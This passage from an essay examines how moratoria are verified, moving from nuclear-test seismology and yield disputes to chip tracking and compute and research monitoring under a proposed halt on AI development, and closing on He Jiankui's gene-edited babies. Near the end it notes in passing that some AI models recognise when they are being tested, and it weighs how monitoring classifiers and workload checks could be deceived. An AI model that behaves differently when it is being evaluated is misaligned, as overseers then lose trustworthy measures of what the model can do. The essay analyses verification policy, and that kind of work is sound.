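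The most useful sign of an explosion is that its surface waves are weak for its size. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, cite a 1971 comparison of earthquakes and nuclear tests in Nevada. When the P-waves were equally large, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times as large as the explosions'. This comparison is often unnecessary because an event's location already rules out a nuclear test. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep for a test or in an implausible place for one.

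The yield of a bomb is the energy it releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Seismologists estimate yield from the P-wave magnitude *m* with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

*Y* is the yield in kilotons, and seismologists find *a* and *b* by measuring explosions whose yield they already know. For the Nevada test site, a 1981 study put *a* at 3.92 and *b* at 0.81, so a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 5.7. But the rock around and beneath a test site affects how much of the energy reaches distant instruments, so a formula from one site can be badly wrong at another.

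### The Geneva experts

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had created public pressure for a ban. In July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor one. They agreed quickly about tests in the air and the sea, which give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A deep underground test can trap its debris, leaving only seismic waves to detect.

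The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier, and those data were disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska, but that recording showed many signals of similar size on the same day.

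The only method the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion should push the ground upwards at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it downwards at some of them. Western scientists pointed out that a technician could reverse the recording by switching a few wires, so they did not want to rely on stations staffed only by the country under suspicion.

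The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a network based on his plan on 21 August.

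Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the events that the network could not identify. Estimates ranged from 20 such events a year, according to the Soviet scientists, to 100, according to the Americans. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. Western governments wanted one after every unidentified event, while the Soviet Union wanted each case decided by a commission whose members would each have a veto. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained that the conference had ignored deliberate cheating, and wrote that cheaters would have a great advantage over inspectors.

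### New data and the big hole

Diplomats took over in October 1958. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new tests in Nevada had undermined the experts' conclusions. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the series had produced useful data, but they suggested that Penney's network would identify 90% of events only if they were larger than about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

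The Soviet delegation first refused to consider the new data because the seismometers were not the type specified in Geneva. It later made better objections, pointing out that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions could measure magnitude properly. Some stations were 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where signals are weak because a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from the surface. Including these signals made the explosions seem smaller. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, this also raised the estimated number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a bomb.

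Romney's estimate was far too high. By the early 1970s it was clear that there were almost no such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China. He had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, while the modern figure is about 7,500, and the network could detect smaller events than he thought. He also could not yet compare surface waves with P-waves, a method seismologists developed too late to affect the negotiations. The estimated number of false positives had determined how much inspection a ban would need, and in 1959 nobody had the data to correct that estimate.

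Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, then worked out how a country might muffle a test. In an ordinary underground test, the blast crushes the surrounding rock. If the bomb is in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this method, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, presented the theory with Latter in Geneva and recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" by an idea that implied cheating on a massive scale. They conceded the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

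Later experiments partly supported both sides. Chemical explosions in 1960 showed that a cavity does muffle the signal, though by less than Latter had calculated. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a cavity weakens slow vibrations by a factor of up to 70, but fast ones by only 7 to 10. Preparing a cavity was also hard. In 1962 American planners expected to prepare one for a 100-ton explosion in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it did not have to keep the work secret, as a country evading a ban would.

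### Arguing over the number of inspections

In 1960 the United States proposed about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government, which suspected that inspectors would spy, later offered three. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev would accept two or three.

Better seismology had made smaller numbers of inspections easier to defend. By August 1962, American data suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. If one of 15 such events was a secret test and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would have a 20% chance of including the test, and ten visits a 67% chance. With 100 unidentified events, inspectors would have needed 20 visits for a 20% chance. Seismologists could supply these percentages, but whether a 20% risk of exposure would deter a government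 was a political question.

Even a generous inspection quota would have been useless if inspectors went to the wrong place. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton nuclear explosion about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. The seismic data placed it outside the 200 square kilometres that a Soviet proposal would have opened to inspection. They also put its depth at 130 kilometres, so analysts following that proposal would have classified it as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct such errors once they had studied the local crust, but not reliably in a region where they had never recorded an explosion of known location.

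### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Nobody was testing during most of this argument. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each hurried through a large series of tests before the talks opened, then stopped. Their moratorium had no treaty, agreed monitoring network or penalties, but it lasted well beyond the first year. France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

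The Soviet Union ended the moratorium at the end of August 1961, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It then began its largest test series to date, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. On 30 October it exploded a bomb of about 58,000 kilotons, the largest ever. The American laboratories were much less ready, because the government had not let them buy even cable in case they appeared to be preparing to test. They managed a small underground test on 15 September. A panel led by Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for the series during the moratorium.

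The moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. Muffled or hidden tests, which had taken up much of the negotiations, played no known part. Because the moratorium covered only explosions, weapons designers could spend three years preparing for its end without breaking it, and these accumulated preparations gave the Soviet Union an advantage. In 1962 the United States proposed that heads of state regularly declare that no preparations were under way, and that each side open its declared test sites to a certain number of inspections a year. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it still included inspections on its territory.

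### Leaving out the tests that were hard to detect

Both sides became more willing to compromise after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The treaty provided for no inspectors or monitoring posts, because each country could detect the prohibited tests with its own instruments. In 1959 Eisenhower had suggested banning only "policeable" tests, but Khrushchev rejected the idea at the time.

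Fallout decreased greatly, but weapons development hardly slowed. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued, and Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Seismologists learned from these explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built Penney's network. If governments had waited a few years, or trusted the more optimistic estimates, the instruments would have been good enough for the treaty they said they wanted.

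### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could easily detect explosions near that size, so the dispute moved to how accurately they could measure the yield.

American analysts had developed their formulas mainly from tests in Nevada, where unusually hot and perhaps partly molten rock beneath the site absorbs P-waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits them well. An explosion there therefore had a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than one of the same yield in Nevada. For the Soviet site, a study from 1992 put *a* at 4.45 and *b* at 0.75. By that formula, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would have estimated its yield as follows:

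| Magnitude correction for the Soviet site | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

The US government made a correction and increased it several times as evidence about the two sites accumulated. But in 1987 the Reagan administration still told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty.

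The Office of Technology Assessment found little support for this in the seismic data. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Some estimates above the limit are inevitable, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher. One group of seismologists, using a correction of 0.35 and both kinds of wave, estimated that the largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, with a maximum of 161.

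Critics of the Soviet Union also pointed out that its largest tests in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty. The Soviet Union could have begun to cheat, but it could also have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site. Statistical studies of all the tests found a pattern consistent with compliance.

Random errors would not have hidden cheating for long. The uncertainty was usually given as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. A country that tested at 300 kilotons would have a 50% chance of an estimate above 300 on each test, and a 97% chance of at least one such estimate over five tests. A test at 150 kilotons has about a 1 in 40 chance of producing an estimate that high. But a mistaken correction pushes every estimate in the same direction, so it can lead analysts to wrongly accuse a country or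 miss its cheating, however many tests they include.

To check the correction, the Americans needed to know the true yield of a Soviet test. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. For the Soviet test on 14 September, American scientists lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) estimated the yield from seismic waves alone, using curves worked out before the test. Their estimate of 113 kilotons was close to the on-site measurements.

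The two governments then negotiated detailed verification rules. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US Senate consented unanimously to the 1974 treaty on 25 September 1990, after nearly a decade of debate. On-site measurement and well-calibrated seismology each had an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, but on-site measurement gave the seismologists a yield that both governments had reason to believe.

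### A global network and a very small event

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its organisation, the CTBTO (2026), has 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities in operation. They record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. The network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the limit Penney hoped for in 1958. But the treaty is not in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until it is.

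In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had conducted a test on 22 June 2020, had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", and had used decoupling to hide its activities, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test.

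Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO confirmed recording two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the signal, but said nobody could confidently determine their cause from its data alone. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

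The signal does not establish whether a nuclear test took place. By the formula for the old Soviet site, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of explosive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* cites a scientific report that a cavity in rock, rather than salt, would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal could therefore have come from a nuclear test of about 110 to 220 tons in such a cavity, or from an ordinary five-ton mining blast. These figures are uncertain because seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions at a different site.

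More sensitive analysis has not settled it either. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's data for signals resembling those of earlier nearby events, a technique that can find much smaller events than routine processing. He found 30 events in the region, including 12 on 22 June. Their times of day suggested that most came from mining and other industry, and analysts still had to check the automatic results. In September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect muffled tests, as Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

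The treaty's zero limit makes such disputes hard to avoid. The main nuclear powers understand it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* notes that negotiators did not define the exact technical limit because it was so difficult to do. No seismic network could check compliance down to zero. The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1988 that a complete ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed whatever a country could gain from tests too small to detect. There would be some gain, since explosions below 100 tons could help in designing simple low-yield weapons. But Trump has used the accusations to threaten American tests "on an equal basis", which would damage the halt far more than one doubtful signal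 would.

### Why detection improved

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no monitoring network or inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts were still arguing about the cause years later. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

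A nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government conducting it cooperates, so scientists had a physical signal to study from the start, even when they interpreted it badly. By contrast, a laboratory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and no one can distinguish the two with a distant instrument.

They also began to share much more data. Before 1960, seismic records were mostly on paper and rarely left the institution that owned them. American seismology received only about $0.7 million a year in national funding. An official panel recommended a huge increase in 1959, and the US government provided the money. It built a worldwide network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, with standard instruments so researchers could compare records of the same event from many places. Their access still depends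 on the countries that host the stations. In 2020 the State Department complained that China had blocked data from its seismic stations, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

Reliable monitoring also took time. Thirty-one years passed between Rainier and the joint experiments of 1988, and much of the evidence came from explosions that a complete ban would have prevented. Governments that halt AI development could not learn from hundreds of violations in this way, so they would have to practise on permitted systems or staged breaches, as seismologists do with chemical explosions.

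The Office of Technology Assessment proposed gaining this experience gradually. The two governments would first ban tests above 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor with confidence, while building a network to detect tests of one or two kilotons. They would lower the limit as the network proved reliable. Governments could introduce an AI moratorium in similar stages if they could start by limiting something measurable, such as the use of AI chips.

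## Verifying a halt to AI training and research

To limit the use of AI chips, governments would first have to know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared ones. A halt on research is harder to verify because a researcher may need only a few chips to test an idea.

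### Finding and counting chips

When an agreement began, each government would declare its AI chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration, and install cameras to confirm that no chips left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could do this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. Most of the other methods the paper reviews need years of research.

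New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner. It had matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. A fuller search would probably trace many more, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

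Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Even a site with 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government tried to hide it. These figures come from open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

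Whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared limit training compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ operations in the Scher agreement to 10²⁷. A site with 10,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, would perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days at half the chips' rated speed, but would need more than six years to perform 10²⁷. A lower limit covers more of the models that might be dangerous, but governments would find breaches much harder to detect.

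Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten methods that the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate this method and on-site inspection as highly effective, although timing replies reveals little about chips in transit or in storage. They judge methods by whether they make smuggling more costly, which is a lower standard than two rival governments would want for a treaty.

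The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some mechanism of this kind on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill makes on-site audits only one of several options and requires them to be "periodic" without requiring them to be unannounced.

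### Checking what owners do with the chips

Inspectors would also need to know what owners use their chips for. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals. Inspectors could check that the chips are used only for inference, which here means running models that are already permitted. Or they could allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, which would interfere less with useful work but is probably harder.

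For either goal, an owner could log every hour that each chip works. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work on separate computers, then check that the hours they could not confirm were too few for a forbidden training run. Larsen and Dean propose similar logs for AI companies, listing the user, model and data for each job, and argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to enforce a cap on the share of its compute that a company uses for capabilities research, but not to rule out a forbidden training run. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 6% of a month's work is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times the limit in the Scher agreement.

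Physical measurements might help check whether chips are doing the work their operators declare. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal what it is doing. The recordings come from one type of Nvidia chip and include training hidden in work declared as inference. Even good results would not show that the method works in a data centre with several types of chip.

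According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads does well when the owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to deceive it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to work out from these records whether the owner had complied.

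Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise the main options into six layers:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Which programs ran on a chip | Needs research, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
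| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs research and a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false declarations | Available now, but depends on the loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews with staff | The same, through inconsistent accounts | Available now, but some people lie well |
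| National intelligence | The same, without the other side's consent | In use for other weapons, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could verify compliance if governments implemented it fully, and they outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they expect that people could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

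A halt today would therefore have to cover more than AI training and research. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that it would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that switching off the chips would also end the economic benefits of running existing models, so restraint would cost much more.

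### Scher's 28 mechanisms for research

Stopping large training runs would leave researchers free to look for better methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with a ban on some AI research. They fall into four groups:

- Eight are for secret projects and include intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants.
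- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves high-risk, as today's leading AI companies would have to do.
- Five check how owners use declared chips.
- Three aim to keep dangerous resources from spreading, such as AI systems that could do the forbidden research.

Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, including leaders' public statements that compliance matters, are not verification in the usual sense. These five might still give other governments some confidence.

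Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. The precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. Exposing a government's secret laboratory would not produce a fine to fund the reward, so the countries in the agreement would have to pay for it themselves.

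Search warrants and inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It entitles members to a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. It may have deterred some cheating anyway, but nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in.

Scher proposes full-time auditors from the international authority for declared organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a vaguer job, because she would have to read code and decide whether it contained a forbidden idea. Scher would have AI systems do much of this reading and pass on only possible violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the AI systems read everything and that nobody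 could trick them.

Another mechanism would use the large, monitored clusters to detect discoveries made elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to train a model on one would submit the code, and reviewers would look for relevant methods that nobody knew before the agreement. Finding one would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. The review would keep the discovery off the largest clusters, but it could not stop a secret project from using it on its own chips.

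### What governments could verify without a definition

Scher leaves open which research an agreement should restrict. This limits the value of the catalogue, because many of its mechanisms require an inspector to recognise the forbidden research. An inspector could read all the code for a tool that catches a model cheating its grader and still not know whether to report the tool as capabilities research.

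Even without such a definition, inspectors could verify where chips are, whether they are switched on, who works at a company and whether it keeps the required records. With better instruments, they could also tell whether anyone was training a model. An agreement could make concealment itself a violation. A whistleblower would then need to know only that a project was undeclared, not how much its research mattered. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could also presume a violation when a party refused to cooperate, as they can under nuclear agreements.

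Governments could also require companies to start keeping records before anyone agreed on a definition. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would make later alterations easier to detect. Two teams of inspectors could then classify the same sample of old projects under a draft definition. If they often disagreed, the definition would not be ready for use. These steps would not stop any research in the meantime, and it would be unfair to punish companies for work they did before it was prohibited.

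### How many chips does research need?

Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates from the original papers how much computing each innovation took to develop. About half could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s.

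Eight H100 chips cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. The agreement Scher proposes would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Some important ideas needed much less computing power than that. By Barnett's figures, a single H100 running at half speed could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in under a day.

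Two facts make the figure of one half less alarming. Barnett counted only the experiments in successful papers, which leaves out failed attempts, earlier research and much of the later testing at larger scale. The hardware researchers used also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still too few for satellites to find reliably, but many more people would know about a project of that size.

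Researchers may also need large clusters to find out which of their ideas matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much more efficient training became between 2017 and 2023. The switch from an older design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Together they made training about 1,300 times as efficient, while everything else added a factor of about 2.6. Both changes help more as models get larger, so a team with a few chips would have seen only a small part of their value. Scher adds that people in the industry report many ideas that work well in small experiments but scale poorly.

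Monitoring large clusters should therefore slow research as well as training, but it is hard to say by how much. All this evidence comes from years when leading developers had plenty of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found methods suited to large models because they were building larger models. During a halt, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work with less compute, and Barnett expects some to succeed.

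### When AI systems do the research

Verification is easier while research depends on people. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. A government could notice if many of them changed jobs or disappeared from public life, and inspectors could interview them. Most would probably stop if their work became a crime. Scher speculates that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

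AI systems are already taking over part of AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts who might reveal it. Companies would then have to keep such models from being stolen, and Scher doubts that their security could withstand a well-resourced state. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become good at research before an agreement starts.

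AI models that do research would be easier to monitor than human scientists in one respect. Recording everything a model writes raises fewer objections than reading everything a scientist writes, which is a serious invasion of privacy. AI companies already run classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs to detect misuse, and could use them to detect forbidden AI research too. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that a company was running the classifiers on every copy of a model. Inspectors could also restrict chips to approved models, but nobody can yet prove that a model can't do the forbidden research.

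It is also unclear how far a large supply of automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two answers from the same limited data. In its baseline model, additional research labour can largely replace compute, so automated researchers could make rapid progress even on a small hidden cluster. Its alternative model assumes that experiments must grow along with frontier models. More labour then achieves very little without more compute, and monitoring large clusters would restrain automated researchers almost as well as human ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, and judges that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level at which AI progress could become self-reinforcing.

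### The costs of inspection

The methods that work best against secret research are often the most intrusive. Scher's list includes software that monitors employees' computers, secure workplaces that ban personal devices, and lie detectors. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, so a false result could put an innocent researcher under suspicion. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

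Companies would worry about their trade secrets, because inspectors need the code and data to re-run part of a training job, and a competitor would pay a great deal to see them. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, but governments would have to build one first. Military secrecy is a harder problem, since an army or intelligence agency may use the same kind of chips as an AI company, and a government is unlikely to show a rival what it computes on them. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors visiting the site of an earthquake would spy, and that fear would be more reasonable in a data centre.

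Inspection could also spread the knowledge it is supposed to contain. Someone who checks code for a forbidden method learns the method if she finds it. If every laboratory had to submit its results before publication, as Scher suggests for high-risk work, the reviewing office would collect ideas for improving AI from all of them, and spies would try to steal the collection. Even from a detailed list of banned topics, readers could learn where experts expect progress. Automated review would reduce the number of people who see the ideas, but spies would then have a reason to steal the reviewing system too.

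Some monitoring devices could also shut chips down. This would make enforcement quick, but whoever controlled the devices could disable another country's hospitals or banks along with its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Giving each party a veto would protect against abuse, but it would let an accused government block a shutdown of its own chips.

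### How close inspectors can get to the prohibited property

The checks that inspectors can make most reliably are also the least direct measures of the danger people fear. Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do. Checking how the chips are used would show whether anyone was training a large model, but not whether the model would be dangerous. Baker and colleagues say their whole approach has this limit. Even if inspectors proved that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, governments would still need a separate reason to believe that this made the model safe.

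Monitoring research gets closer to the cause of new capabilities, because it can reveal whether people are looking for better methods. But it depends much more on judgement, and finding no violations would not show that existing models were safe. Under a moratorium on artificial consciousness, none of these checks would reveal whether a permitted model already had experiences.

One of Scher's mechanisms does examine capabilities directly. If an agreement had stopped both large training runs and research, new models should not be much more capable than old ones. Inspectors would test models regularly and look for unexplained improvements. They would only have to decide whether capability had increased, not how much capability is dangerous. But developers still can't predict well how much a permitted change will improve a model, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Scher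 therefore treats the results as grounds for an investigation, not as proof. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which the operators of a secret project would not give them.

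## Securing compliance

Inspectors could miss a secret project, so a halt on AI research would depend partly on people choosing to comply even when they could get away with breaking it. Biologists made that choice in 1974 and virologists in 2012. Scientists who edit human embryos are a more revealing case because one of them did what the others had held back from doing.

### The 2015 statement and He Jiankui

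By 2015 researchers could use CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, to alter the genes of a human embryo. A child born from such an embryo could pass the change on to later generations. That December the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. In its closing statement, the organising committee, chaired by David Baltimore, said that laboratory research could continue but that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad consensus in society that the proposed use was appropriate.

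The committee did not call this a moratorium and had no power to punish anyone. The scope was clear, since a doctor knows whether she has transferred an edited embryo to a womb. But the conditions for going ahead were vague, because the committee did not specify how safe the procedure had to be or how anyone would recognise a consensus.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene the virus uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors could already reliably prevent a father from passing the virus to his children. A third edited child was born the next year.

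None of the usual restraints stopped him. Funders had no leverage over him because, according to Chinese investigators, he had raised the money himself. An ethics committee should have reviewed the work, but a court later found that his team had forged the approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public. Fear for his reputation did not deter him either. He had hired a publicist and recorded videos for the announcement, so he evidently expected admiration. Chinese rules from 2003 forbade the procedure but set no specific criminal penalty for it.

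He Jiankui was punished only after he had implanted edited embryos. His university fired him, no journal published his account of the experiment, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment since the third baby with edited genes was born.

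Concern for reputation restrains people much less when they can dispute whether they broke a moratorium. Peers could condemn He Jiankui quickly because nobody doubted what he had done. A company accused of training a model with a prohibited capability could reply that the tests were inconclusive, and some experts would agree.

### The 2019 call and those who refused it

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Françoise Baylis and Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter. They wanted governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries and found broad agreement among its citizens. The US National Institutes of Health supported the call.

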